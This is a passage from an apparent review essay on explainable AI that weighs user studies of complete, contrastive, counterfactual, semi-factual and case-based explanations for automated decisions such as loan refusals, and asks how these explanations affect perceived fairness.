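where $\omega(s,a)$ is the expected result of making move $a$ there and $\alpha$ is a threshold that the user sets. At one position in their example, the expected remaining distance was 5.667 squares after moving east and 9.667 after moving south. The difference of 4 exceeded the threshold of zero, so the position was critical.

Of the participants, 57.7% chose the full description and 26.3% chose the selective one, which also scored lower for understanding. For a single move, 46% preferred to hear the reason, that it led to the shortest route, while 38% preferred the bare description. Adding reasons to the selective version did not raise understanding above that of the full description. But no version gave a reason for every move, which would have been the closest equivalent to Jane's complete explanation.

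Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues surveyed 82 people for *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (2018), about an agent that had learned to cross a grid while avoiding traps and a monster. Participants chose the more helpful explanation from each pair, then identified the properties that had influenced their choice. They preferred explanations that gave plenty of information to those that gave little, and explanations of the agent's overall strategy to explanations of a single action. Some explanations covered all the expected consequences and others covered only those that distinguished the agent's behaviour from an alternative, but the results don't directly compare these two types.

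In Maruf and colleagues' experiments, participants who preferred the longer, contrastive explanations never had to give up any reasons to get a contrast. Given the findings above, people may like a contrast best when it is added to the full reasons.

### Effort that helps and effort that doesn't

Jane's bank uses three features, but a lender that uses dozens could easily overwhelm her with a full list. Whether the lender should shorten the list depends on where the effort of reading it comes from. Ahn and colleagues draw on a distinction between three kinds of cognitive load, or mental effort. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the material, extraneous load comes from poor presentation, and germane load comes from building an understanding.

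Suppose the bank sends Jane its factors in database order, with codes instead of names. She will spend most of her effort deciphering the page, which is extraneous load. The bank could remove much of that load and still list every factor by using plain names, putting the largest factors first and printing her recorded values beside them. Jane would still have to grasp that each thousand of debt takes away two points, and work out what that means for her own plans. If the bank left debt out to spare her that work, she would understand less about the refusal.

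Winikoff's full explanations contained a lot of unnecessary material. The one about the cupboard stated that the robot had not collected the ingredients, that it had not collected everything it needed, and that it wanted to collect everything it needed. A full explanation without this repetition might have earned more trust. Winikoff expected contrastive explanations to require less effort because they were shorter, but didn't measure effort. Chen and colleagues measured time and found that people spent less of it on the selective description than on the full one. People given the selective description also reported understanding less, so some of the extra time spent on the full description may have been useful.

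Ramon and colleagues found that people mostly preferred explanations with six factors to those with three, although the difference was unclear for refusals of small loans. Participants chose on behalf of fictional customers, and nobody saw a list of thirty factors. Jane doesn't have to memorise a letter, so the common estimate that short-term memory holds about seven items, which Ramon and colleagues mention, needn't limit how many reasons she gets. The bank could put the main reasons on the first page and the rest on a second, where she can check them if something looks wrong.

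## Does the kind of decision determine which comparison people want?

In Ahn and colleagues' survey, complete explanations did best on average across six cases: a refused loan, a late arrival, two heart-risk results and two film recommendations. In three of these cases, at least one comparison did as well or better, though not always the same one. Ahn and colleagues conclude that no explanation suits every context, which is probably right, but their survey doesn't show which features of a decision make the difference. Researchers have so far isolated two features: whether the result is good or bad, which matters, and the size of a loan, which seems to matter little. The evidence about urgency, subject matter and people's control over the result is only suggestive.

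### How the survey worked

Ahn and colleagues published the paper in 2025 but collected the data on three days between January and April 2022, before ChatGPT made it common to ask AI for explanations. They registered the experiment in advance and recruited 839 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They limited one of the three rounds to people aged 55 or over because few people that age use such sites.

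The researchers analysed 698 responses after excluding people who seemed not to have tried. They excluded anyone who gave the same order in all five main ranking questions, and anyone who changed the default order of preference only once. These rules probably removed many careless answers, but they would also have removed anyone who sincerely thought the explanations deserved the same order for detail, clarity, usefulness and trust.

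Each participant read one randomly chosen vignette, so about 116 people judged each one. In one, a bank refuses a loan to a 67-year-old retiree who wants to renovate her home. In another, a driving app predicts that the user will arrive 20 minutes later than usual. Two concern the risk of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, with a bad result in one and a good result in the other. The last two concern film recommendations, one welcome and one unwelcome.

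Participants first rated how much was at stake, how much professional knowledge the decision required and how quickly someone had to make it. They then read all six explanations in random order and ranked them by overall preference and on four other measures: whether the explanation was detailed enough, helped them understand the decision, helped them see what to do, and made them trust the system enough to act on it. They also ranked the explanations by how easily they could pick out the important information and how much each one improved their understanding.

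| Explanation | Compares the person with | Information | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Nobody | All the causes | Best on every measure of value |
| Past-self comparison | Their own past | Minimal | In between |
| Opposite-outcome comparison | Someone with the other result | Minimal | In between |
| Counterfactual | A hypothetical self | Minimal | Second worst for detail and understanding |
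| Case-based, thorough | Someone with the same result | All the causes | Second worst for trust and usefulness |
| Case-based, short | Someone with the same result | Minimal | Worst on every measure of value |

Participants had more trouble picking out the important information in the complete explanation than in most of the others, but they thought it improved their understanding the most. The important information was easiest to pick out in the counterfactual, which contained the least information.

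The order of preference changed for some vignettes. For the late arrival, the past-self comparison did about as well as the complete explanation. It attributed the delay to heavy snow and contrasted this with the user's usual, punctual trips, which had no snow and good traffic. For the bad heart result, the opposite-outcome comparison did as well as the complete explanation. For the refused loan, the counterfactual and the opposite-outcome comparison were the most popular, and the complete explanation did worse than in any other vignette. Ahn and colleagues don't single out a close competitor to the complete explanation for the good heart result or the film recommendations.

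A plausible explanation after the fact is that a commuter already thinks of a delay as a departure from the usual trip, while a refused borrower wants to know what they would have needed to be approved. Several other things could have produced the same pattern.

### What else could explain the rankings

The contrastive explanations gave fewer causes than the complete one, so participants may have been choosing between amounts of information as well as between comparisons. The two case-based explanations help separate these effects a little, because they make the same comparison in different amounts of detail. The short one came last on every measure, so detail does seem to matter. The thorough one covered all the causes, as the complete explanation did, but it did worse, so adding a similar person apparently didn't help. But nobody saw a past-self comparison that listed all the causes. When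 the short past-self comparison matched the complete explanation for the late arrival, the comparison may have made up for the lack of detail, or participants may not have wanted much detail about a traffic delay.

The loan result is harder to explain by the amount of information. Two short explanations beat the full one, but the past-self comparison was also short and wasn't among the favourites, so brevity can't be the whole reason. Wanting to hear about an approval can't be the whole reason either, because a past-self comparison also describes one.

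According to the counterfactual, the retiree could have got the loan if she had been employed and had a higher income. This is poor advice for someone who has stopped working at 67, so its popularity is a little odd. Participants may have valued knowing what the bank wanted even if she couldn't provide it. They may also have thought of their own lives instead of hers, since more than three-quarters of them were under 55.

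Ahn and colleagues also gave each kind of explanation only one wording per vignette, and that wording had to mention particular features. In written comments, 135 participants justified their rankings by a feature that an explanation did or didn't mention. One wrote that "not being employed is the most critical problem." That participant might have ranked any explanation highly if it mentioned employment. Another 524 comments praised qualities such as ease, clarity or detail, and only 77 discussed whom the explanation compared the person with.

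Another drawback of rankings is that one of the six explanations can rise only if another falls. The complete explanation's low ranking for the loan and the counterfactual's high one are therefore not fully independent results. Rankings also don't show how strongly someone preferred their first choice to their second.

The statistics are weakest for the results by vignette, which matter most here. Ahn and colleagues compare average ratings within each vignette but report no tests of the differences between explanations, so when they call two explanations comparable, they haven't shown that people liked them equally. For the pairwise tests elsewhere in the paper, they lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/6, or about 0.008, because there were six explanations and six vignettes. But six explanations make 15 pairs, or 90 comparisons across six vignettes on each measure, which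 would call for a threshold of about 0.0006. The loan result has the most support, because a separate path analysis of the same data also linked the refused loan to higher ratings for the counterfactual.

Even if all the differences in preference are real, the vignettes vary in too many ways to show what caused them. Participants rated the loan, the late arrival and the bad heart result as more urgent and higher in stakes than the film recommendations. Since these three share both properties, neither can explain why participants preferred different comparisons among them. The loan vignette also says that the applicant had always been careful with money and was surprised by the refusal, and surprise is one of the classic reasons for wanting a contrast.

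The two heart vignettes come closest to a controlled test in the survey, because they share a subject but differ in result. The opposite-outcome comparison was about as popular as the complete explanation only when the result was bad. People may therefore want different explanations for good and bad news, but the evidence is weak because the two groups had different participants and the survey reports no statistical test.

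The paper's discussion section contradicts its results in places, and the results are the better guide. Ahn and colleagues write that contrastive explanations were less effective in time-sensitive situations and when the outcome was a matter of winning or losing, but their results show the reverse. The past-self comparison did well for the late arrival, which they present as highly time-sensitive, and the counterfactual and the opposite-outcome comparison did best for the refused loan, their example of a win or a loss. They also conclude that people favoured short explanations mainly when a decision required little professional knowledge, although a short comparison did as well as the complete explanation for a heart diagnosis.

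### Approvals and refusals

Ramon and colleagues had already tested the effect of good versus bad news in 2021, with a design that separates it from most other differences. They used conjoint analysis, a method from market research. Respondents chose repeatedly between two explanations that differed in several ways at once, and a statistical model estimated how much each property contributed to the choice.

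Participants always chose between a counterfactual and a ranked list of factors. The list was either one-sided, with only the factors that had favoured the decision, or two-sided, with those that had counted against it as well. The two explanations in each pair also differed in length (three or six features) and in specificity (a particular website, for example, or sports websites in general). Because these properties varied separately, Ramon and colleagues could estimate the appeal of a counterfactual apart from the effect of its length, which wasn't possible in the 2025 survey.

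In the first study, 216 people in the United States made six choices about why someone had seen an online advertisement and six about why a bank had refused a loan. The second study had 960 respondents and dealt only with loans. Ramon and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to one of four situations: a mortgage or a small loan for a laptop, either approved or refused.

The model gives each property a score, called a part-worth. An explanation's total value $V$ is the sum of its part-worths, and the probability of choosing explanation $A$ over explanation $B$ is

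$$\Pr(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_A-V_B)}}$$

Equal values give a probability of 50%. The table shows the average part-worths. The last two columns show how often, according to the formula, a respondent with these average preferences would choose the counterfactual over an otherwise identical list.

| Decision | Counterfactual | One-sided list | Two-sided list | Chooses counterfactual over one-sided | Chooses counterfactual over two-sided |
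|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement shown | −0.44 | 0.77 | −0.33 | 23% | 47% |
| Loan refused (first study) | 0.13 | −0.03 | −0.10 | 54% | 56% |
| Laptop loan approved | −0.92 | 0.04 | 0.87 | 28% | 14% |
| Mortgage approved | −1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 20% | 17% |
| Laptop loan refused | −0.15 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 45% | 43% |
| Mortgage refused | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 51% | 51% |

After an approval, people clearly preferred both kinds of list to the counterfactual. After a refusal, no difference between the formats was statistically significant in either study. So a refusal made counterfactuals less unpopular, but it didn't make them the favourite. People sometimes cite this work as evidence that refused applicants prefer counterfactuals, which goes further than the results in the table support, although those results don't rule out a small preference either way.

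The difference between approvals and refusals is more convincing than the tie. For laptop loans, the 95% interval for the counterfactual's part-worth runs from −1.23 to −0.67 after an approval and from −0.38 to 0.03 after a refusal. The intervals for mortgages don't overlap either. Since Ramon and colleagues randomly assigned people to approvals and refusals and kept the type of loan the same, the loan decision is the most likely cause of the difference.

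The size of the loan made little difference to this pattern. Counterfactuals were almost equally unpopular after approvals of either size, and about as popular as the other comparisons after refusals of either size. This counts against the idea that people want counterfactuals whenever a lot is at stake. But the evidence only covers loans, and participants only imagined being refused, which is much less upsetting than a real refusal.

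Ramon and colleagues expected counterfactuals to do better after refusals, partly because of the positive test strategy. They also drew on research suggesting that bad news makes people think about avoiding bad outcomes, and a counterfactual explains how they could have avoided the refusal. The experiment doesn't test either mechanism. A simpler possibility is that a counterfactual is useful only after a refusal. Suppose the bank approves an applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 6 and one year in the job, and tells him it would have refused him with a debt of 7. He learns how narrowly he passed, but he already has the loan.

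The format of the explanations may have mattered too. The ranked lists were charts with numerical weights, while the counterfactuals were sentences, some with awkward double negatives. The format could have made people dislike counterfactuals in general, but it can't easily explain why they disliked them less after a refusal. Respondents were also choosing what a fictional customer would prefer.

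The counterfactual did better in the 2025 survey, where it was one of the two favourites for the refused loan. This may be partly because the complete explanation it competed with was written out in prose, which may be less attractive than a ranked chart. The 2025 participants also ranked six explanations instead of choosing between two. In both studies, counterfactuals did relatively well after a refusal. Neither study gives good reason to expect the same of past-self comparisons, which Ramon and colleagues didn't include and which were not among the favourites in the loan vignette.

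### "Even if" explanations

If counterfactuals are of little use to someone who has just received good news, another hypothetical comparison, the *semi-factual explanation*, may suit them better. It describes a change to the person's record that would not alter the result, and usually begins with "even if". Jane's bank could tell its typical approved applicant, who has an income of 55, a debt of 8 and six years in the job, "Even if your debt rose to 18, we would still approve you." The score would fall from 57 to 37, which is still above 30.

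A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change that reverses the decision. A semi-factual search usually looks for a large change that leaves it alone. Kenny and Huang (2023), in *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes*, add that the change should be one the person would welcome, such as a smaller down payment or shorter working hours. Their method chooses a set of changes $a_1, \dots, a_m$ to a person's record $x$ by maximising

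$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} P(x,a_i)\,G(x,a_i) + \gamma R$$

$G$ is the person's gain from a change, and $P$ is how plausible the resulting record is. Because they are multiplied, a huge gain counts for little if the record is implausible. $R$ rewards variety among the suggestions, and $\gamma$ sets how much variety matters. Records close to each suggested one must also get the good result. Without that condition, the bank could correctly tell its typical applicant that a debt of 21.5 would be fine, but this would leave the applicant at exactly 30 points, where the slightest pay cut would lead to a refusal.

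Kenny and Huang also ran what they describe as the first user test in explainable AI to compare semi-factuals with counterfactuals. Fifteen people in the United States read about three approved loans and three refused ones, saw both kinds of explanation for each, and rated their usefulness from 1 to 5. On average, they rated semi-factuals more useful after approvals (3.60, against 2.33 for counterfactuals) and counterfactuals more useful after refusals (4.53, against 2.6 for semi-factuals).

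Fifteen people is a very small sample, although each of them judged both explanations for both results and the differences were statistically significant. The test also helps to interpret the conjoint studies. Both explanations compare the applicant with a hypothetical version of themselves, so people who rated the counterfactual low after an approval weren't objecting to hypothetical comparisons in general. People seem to have wanted the hypothetical that showed them how to get a loan after a refusal, or a chance of a better deal after an approval. Banks may not want to give the second kind of explanation, since a larger down payment lowers their risk.

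Semi-factuals are more troubling after a refusal. The bank could truthfully tell Jane, "Even if your income had been 50, we would still have refused you," because she would have scored 29. It could also truthfully tell her that an income of 51 would have got her the loan. The two incomes are only a thousand apart, but the first statement makes her income sound irrelevant and her case hopeless, while the second gives her a target.

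In an example from Aryal and Keane's survey *Even if Explanations* (2023), Philip has an allergic reaction after eating an ice-cream sundae. Psychologists have found that telling people he would have had the reaction even if he had chosen the banana split weakens the link they see between his choice and the reaction. It also leads them to think of other desserts that would have made no difference, whereas an "if only" explanation leads them to think of desserts that wouldn't have caused it. "Even if" explanations, or semi-factuals, can discourage people from questioning an outcome, so a bank could use them to reduce complaints.

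One way to make semi-factuals more informative is to say why the change would make no difference. Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, give the example of Mark, who has a credit score of 550 and has borrowed $20,000. An ordinary semi-factual tells him that he could have borrowed $65,000. A fuller one adds that his fair credit score makes this possible. To find that reason, their method raises the loan amount in steps and looks for the other feature whose contribution to the model's prediction grows the most as the amount becomes less favourable to approval. The method wouldn't work with Jane's bank, where the points for each feature don't depend on the other features.

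Aryal and Keane showed 15 people 32 loan scenarios each, half approved and half refused, and asked which explanation would be more useful to the customer. People chose the fuller version, with the added reason, 69% of the time after approvals and 80% after refusals. In a second test, 15 other people chose between two ordinary semi-factuals, one describing a larger change to a feature than the other. They chose the larger change 69% of the time after approvals and 81% after refusals. The significance tests seem to treat every choice as independent, even though each person made 16 of the choices behind each percentage, so they probably overstate how certain the results are.

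Neither test included a counterfactual, so the higher percentages after refusals show only that refused applicants find some semi-factuals better than others, not that they want semi-factuals. The extra reason also made the explanation longer, which was also a problem in the 2025 survey. Still, the result suggests that people prefer a comparison that comes with some of the reasons, whether the news is good or bad.

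### Urgency and the ability to act

Decisions also differ in how quickly people need to respond and in whether they can do anything about the result. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, studied both in the context of smart homes and offices, where devices follow rules such as turning on a lamp after dark. The 17 participants, whom the researchers knew personally or found through contacts, saw six scenes in which a device did something confusing. For each scene, they ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual and no explanation.

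For example, the causal explanation for one scene was that the blinds were only halfway down because someone had pressed the button twice and the plant lights were off. The counterfactual explanation was that the blinds would have gone all the way down if the plant lights had been on.

Participants preferred neither causal nor counterfactual explanations overall. They ranked the causal explanation first slightly more often than the counterfactual, but also ranked it last more often. They rated the wording of causal explanations much higher (4.24 against 2.94 on average) but the content of the two about equally (3.53 for causal explanations and 3.65 for counterfactuals). They leaned towards causal explanations under time pressure, and towards counterfactuals when they wanted to change the situation or when the counterfactual suggested something they could do.

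This fits the loan studies, since a refused applicant, unlike an approved one, wants to change the situation. But the scenes differed in setting, device, urgency and wording, so Trapp and colleagues can't say which mattered. Causal explanations did best in the first two scenes, but if everyone saw the scenes in the same order, participants may simply have got used to the clumsier counterfactuals by the later ones.

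It is also unclear which scenes let people act. Trapp and colleagues describe the scene with a locked meeting room as having an actionable counterfactual, but the counterfactual was that the door would be open if it were not before 8:30 in the morning, and nobody can change the time. They describe a scene with an air conditioner as offering no action, though its counterfactual involved opening a door and a window. Their finding about the ability to act is plausible, but it needs a clearer test.

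In a larger study of urgency, *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) showed 140 older adults illustrated stories about a voice assistant that gives an elderly man routine reminders and emergency alerts. The assistant explained itself by citing either something he had told it before or what was happening around him at the time. Explanations based on his current surroundings had a particular advantage in emergencies. Every participant judged both situations, so differences between people can't account for this. But an emergency is more dangerous than a routine reminder as well as more urgent, and the study doesn't separate the effect of danger from that of urgency.

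Mathur and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt that past-self comparisons suit urgent situations in general, although the late-arrival vignette might suggest they do. A driver who is running late can compare today's journey with the usual one, but a comparison with the past is no use to someone whose stove is on fire. However, Mathur and colleagues did not test different kinds of comparison, and citing what someone said last week is different from comparing their present with their past. Participants in all of these studies could also take their time over an imaginary emergency, so nobody has yet tested which explanation people want when they are really in a hurry.

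### One kind of decision can contain many questions

All of this assumes that one vignette can represent a kind of decision. The 2025 survey used one vignette each for a refused loan, a late arrival and a bad heart result. If people had preferred a different comparison in another vignette about a refused loan, the original result would reflect the vignette used rather than refusals in general.

Winikoff's experiment with the pancake robot and the rescue drone shows that this danger is real. Participants' preferences switched between the contrastive and the full explanation from one of the robot's actions to the next, a change as large as any between the vignettes in the 2025 survey.

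A contrast also has to match what people expected, which can vary from one refusal to the next. Jane may have been confident of getting her loan, while another applicant may have had little hope and want only to know whether it is worth trying again. Both got bad news, which gives the bank some reason to include a counterfactual in both letters, but it would have to ask them to learn what they had expected.

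Even for a single action, an average can be misleading. In one of the drone scenarios, Winikoff found no overall preference because people's answers formed two clusters, one favouring the full explanation and the other favouring the contrast.

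## Do comparisons with other people make a decision seem unfair?

An applicant can understand a comparison and still resent it. If the bank tells Jane about a similar customer who never repaid a loan, she may reply that she isn't that customer. Two studies, from 2018 and 2019, found that people thought automated decisions were less fair when the explanation cited similar cases. The later study's evidence is weak, and the effect in the earlier one appeared mostly when people could compare several explanations. Both studies used similar people who had gone on to do something bad, such as having an accident, so they provide little evidence about comparisons with someone who got the loan.

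### What people mean by a fair decision

Psychologists who study how people react to decisions, mostly at work, distinguish four kinds of perceived justice. Procedural justice concerns the process and reasoning behind a decision. Distributive justice concerns whether people get the outcomes they deserve. Interactional justice is about treating people with dignity and respect, and informational justice is about giving them candid, thorough explanations that suit their needs. Jane could think the bank explained its decision well and considered the right factors, but still feel that she deserved the loan.

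The four kinds tend to go together. A good explanation helps people judge the process, and people who accept the process are more likely to accept the outcome. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, tested whether this also holds when a computer decides. They wrote short cases in which a system refused someone a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, froze a bank account, or moved a passenger off an overbooked flight. Each case came with no explanation or with one of four styles, which would look roughly like this for Jane:

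| Style | What it contains | Example for Jane |
|---|---|---|
| Input influence | How much each factor counted for or against | Income +38, debt −24, time in job +3 |
| Sensitivity | How far each factor would have to change to alter the result | An income of 51, a debt of 5.5 or five years and four months in the job |
| Case-based | The most similar person in the system's data | A past customer with an income of 40, a debt of 12 and one year in the job failed to repay |
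| Demographic | Statistics about people in the same categories | 30% of customers in your age group failed to repay |

Input influence is close to a complete explanation, and sensitivity is a set of counterfactual explanations. The case-based style needs more care, because it can report what the other person did instead of what the system decided about them. In one of Binns and colleagues' cases, an insurer denies its lowest price to Sarah, who is 35 and drives 800 miles a month. The insurer cites Claire, a 38-year-old who drove 850 miles a month and had an accident the following year. It is using Claire's accident as evidence about Sarah, not showing that it treats similar drivers alike.

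### One explanation or four

Binns and colleagues first asked 19 people in a British city to think aloud as they each considered 15 cases. They then ran two online experiments. In one, 325 people each judged 12 cases, all with the same style of explanation or all with none. In the other, 65 people read about someone whom four lenders or four insurers had turned down, each of which gave a different style of explanation. Participants in all three studies rated how well they understood the process, whether the system had used appropriate factors, whether the process was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome.

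People who saw only one style gave similar ratings whichever style it was, except for their ratings of the factors and, in the loan cases, of the process. The loan result only just reached significance (p = 0.046), which could easily happen by chance when researchers run many tests.

People who saw all four styles gave case-based explanations lower ratings for the factors and the process, and in the loan cases they also thought the outcome was less deserved. Case-based explanations were consistently rated below sensitivity explanations and occasionally below the other two styles. Binns and colleagues suggest that people who keep seeing one style get used to it and pay more attention to the details of each case.

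Jane will normally get one letter from one bank, so these results give her bank little reason to fear that citing a similar case will make the refusal seem unfair. The risk is greater if she applies to several lenders and can compare their letters. Participants in the 2025 survey also read all their explanations together, which may have made them judge the case-based ones more harshly than a real applicant would.

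Explaining a decision clearly may do little to make it seem fair. How fair people rated the process correlated more closely with whether they thought the person deserved the outcome (0.69) than with how well they understood the process (0.40).

### Other people's failures

The interviews help explain the low ratings. One participant said Joel's bad performance didn't mean Jing would perform badly too, because other things could have influenced Joel. Another pointed out that nobody knew why John hadn't repaid his loan, and that he might have become terminally ill. A third thought the lender should look at an applicant's ability to repay, "not characteristics of others who couldn't pay back the loan."

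Some participants objected to the amount of evidence instead. One wanted to know how many previous customers the system had used, and another assumed that it must have looked at more people than John. A bank could answer this complaint by citing more cases, but that wouldn't satisfy the participant who said that a statistic was "reducing a human being to a percentage" and didn't account for the man's actual ability.

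Several participants were more willing to accept a judgement based on a person's own conduct. One agreed with refusing a loan to a man with existing debts because he had already "proven not to be able to pay it back." The same participant thought drivers who had caused many accidents deserved to pay more. Another disagreed with an outcome because the woman affected hadn't made any poor decisions that led to it. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) similarly reports that people think it fairer to use a feature if it is relevant, if it helps to cause the outcome and if people have some choice about it.

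This gives some indirect support to past-self comparisons, since they are about the applicant's own record. But neither Binns and colleagues nor the 2019 study tested comparisons of this kind. A person's record also reflects bad luck as well as conduct. Jane, for example, may have changed jobs because her employer closed.

The objection to being judged by other people's failures applies to the decision as well as the explanation. Jane's bank presumably subtracts two points for each thousand of debt because past customers with large debts were less likely to repay. If it sends her a list of factors, the score still depends on those customers, but the list doesn't mention them. She might accept the list and reject the similar case even though both rest on the same kind of evidence. One of Binns and colleagues' participants saw this and objected to any system that has to generalise from other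 people.

Yet people also need others in order to judge fairness. *Designing Fair AI for Managing Employees in Organizations* (2020) describes how workers assess their pay by comparing it with the work they put in and with what others get for the same work. They use the other person as a standard for how the system should treat them, not as a sign of how they will behave. Jane can therefore object when the bank cites a stranger's default against her and, without contradicting herself, demand to know why it approved a colleague with the same record. An opposite-outcome comparison answers that question, but the fairness studies from 2018 and 2019 didn't include one.

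A better-worded explanation may not satisfy people who object to the automated process itself. Some interviewees complained about the lack of negotiation or human contact. In a loan experiment with 267 people, *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision Making* found that explanations made people feel more fairly informed, while the chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. It found no evidence that human oversight helped.

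### A test with a real model

Binns and colleagues invented their explanations, but in *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) generated the same four styles of explanation from a working model that predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. They trained it on the Broward County, Florida, records that ProPublica had used to investigate racial bias in COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring system. The model used race, age, the seriousness of the charge and past convictions, and was right about 67% of the time.

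Dodge and colleagues recruited 160 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person saw one style of explanation and one of two versions of the model, trained either on the original data or on data the researchers had adjusted to reduce racial bias. The eight combinations had only about 20 people each. Participants saw predictions about six defendants and rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the software had made each one.

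Participants rated the case-based style the least fair, but only narrowly. After adjusting for participants' existing views on race and machine learning, Dodge and colleagues found that it scored lower than input influence (p = 0.06) and demographic explanations (p = 0.08), though neither difference meets the usual threshold of 0.05. They report no clear difference from the sensitivity style. The 2018 study also found case-based explanations the least fair, but there the sensitivity style was the only one that consistently scored higher.

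The demographic result suggests that participants did not simply dislike any reference to other people, since demographic explanations also rely on them. Their comments suggest a narrower problem. Dodge and colleagues' system looked for past defendants with exactly the same recorded features and gave the percentage who had done what the model predicted. One participant complained that it had compared the defendant with only 22 people, of whom little more than half had reoffended. Others said that the percentage revealed little about how the software worked, or doubted that any two people were identical. But some thought it fair to compare people with similar histories.

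### When an explanation reveals a real fault

The participant's complaint about the 22 defendants was reasonable. For 16% of the defendants in the test data, fewer than half of the identical past defendants had done what the model predicted. For 24%, the share was between 45% and 55%, so the past cases gave hardly any support either way. An explanation that showed this would make the prediction look unfair, and people would be right to rate it lower. A list of factors could make the same prediction look much better supported.

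A low fairness rating can thus be a sign that an explanation is working. Dodge and colleagues allowed for this in their experiment by including defendants whose prediction would have changed if their race alone had been different. For such a defendant, the sensitivity explanation was that the software would have predicted no reoffending if he had been white.

The model's arithmetic shows why such cases are rare. It adds up weighted features to get a number $z$ and converts this to a probability of reoffending:

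$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The model predicts reoffending when $p$ is above 50%, which means $z$ is above zero. In the version trained on the original data, being African American added 0.177 to $z$. Changing a Black defendant's race to white could reverse a prediction of reoffending only if $z$ was between 0 and 0.177, where $p$ is between 50% and about 54%. Dodge and colleagues found 23 defendants, Black or white, for whom changing race changed the prediction, and the model's confidence was at most 54% for each of them. Race also raised the predicted risk of every other Black defendant, but a sensitivity explanation wouldn't have mentioned it because changing it wouldn't have changed their predictions. An input influence explanation would have shown everyone the weight given to race.

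Participants rated predictions as less fair when race had made the difference, and the gap was largest with sensitivity explanations. But the participants who considered race a fair or neutral factor to use, about a third of the total, didn't rate the original model as less fair than the adjusted one.

The same limits apply to comparisons with real people. Suppose Jane's bank secretly took 3 points off every woman's score. The approved stranger, a man with an income of 40, a debt of 6 and one year in his job, scores 31. A woman with the same record would score 28, and the bank would refuse her. Comparing the two would expose the penalty because they differ only in sex. But Jane would now score 14, and a man with her record would score 17. The bank would refuse both, so comparing the decisions would suggest equal treatment, even though the penalty takes as many points from Jane as a year in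 her job adds.

Comparing a matched pair can also fail to reveal indirect discrimination. Suppose women at this bank have shorter job records because more of them take career breaks. Counting years in the current job then puts women at a disadvantage, but comparing a man and a woman who each have one year in their job won't show this, because he gets no more points than she does. Statistics for all men and women could reveal the pattern, but they wouldn't settle whether it was unfair, since the groups might also differ in income and debt.

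Auditors can also compare the reasons for decisions, not just the results. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) matches credit applicants of similar merit from different demographic groups, then checks whether the model's explanations for them are consistent. In Jane's case, this could reveal that a man with her record needs an income of 51 for approval while she needs 54. The method doesn't require a causal model, but someone has to decide which features count as merit, and one of those features, such as time in the current job, might itself be a source of unfairness.

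### Looking unfair and being unfair

People can also be wrong about what an explanation reveals. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked people to decide, with AI recommendations, whether short biographies belonged to professors or teachers. Two models made identical recommendations, including the same mistakes, which tended to follow gender stereotypes. The explanations highlighted gendered words for one group and words about the work for the other.

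Participants thought the AI less fair when its explanations showed gendered words, and they overruled it more often when it followed a stereotype. But they were no better at telling its right recommendations from its wrong ones. They corrected some stereotyped mistakes and also overruled some correct recommendations. This spread the errors more evenly between men and women but didn't make the decisions more accurate. When the explanations showed words about work, participants thought the AI fairer and accepted more of its stereotyped mistakes. An explanation that doesn't mention gender can therefore reassure people without good reason.

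A more recent experiment gave people a direct warning about bias. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 people in the United States decide whether to grant parole. To keep the original data from influencing the results, they copied each real criminal history across four invented groups (Black men, Black women, white men and white women). Participants decided alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the bias.

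On average, a participant's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates by 26.6 percentage points when the participant decided alone, 16.7 with a recommendation and 11.1 with the bias chart as well. The gap between men and women shrank almost as much.

Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart, and smaller samples produce larger gaps by chance. Someone who is right 60% of the time about everyone, which was roughly the participants' accuracy, would show an average gap of about 27 points after judging four people from each group, 19 after eight and 14 after sixteen. Chance alone would therefore produce a decline much like the one Daish and colleagues found, although they concluded from a simulation that the different numbers of decisions didn't matter. This makes their results poor evidence that exposing bias makes people fairer. The participants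 were also making the decisions rather than receiving them.

### Complaints about personal data

Some participants in the 2025 survey raised fairness in their comments, although the questions did not cover it directly. Ahn and colleagues report that 32 people considered demographic information, such as gender, age or marital status, irrelevant or unnecessary. Of these, 27 had read about film recommendations and only five about the refused loan. Some worried about privacy or profiling, meaning the use of personal data to sort people into types. One wrote that anything involving "demographics or comparisons raises questions of profiling", and another that the data collected "makes me distrust the system."

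Leaving out comparisons wouldn't satisfy people who object to the use of demographic data, because a complete explanation would still have to list age and marital status if the system uses them. Hiding those features might prevent complaints, but it would also hide the system's use of the data people object to.

Other comments were about comparison itself. Fourteen people disliked being compared with others, and 14 disliked being compared with similar people, but 17 liked comparison with typical or similar people. The numbers are small because most people didn't mention the subject. The people who disliked comparison with others ranked both case-based explanations last, but on average they placed the opposite-outcome comparison, which also involves another person, above the complete explanation.

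### The people used as comparisons

The other person may object too. Suppose the bank tells Jane that it approved someone with an income of 40, a debt of 6 and one year in the job. It doesn't name him, but if Jane knows a colleague on that salary who joined the firm a year ago and has just got a loan, she can work out how much he owes. Privacy researchers call this a linkage attack, because it links an anonymous record to a person through facts someone already knows.

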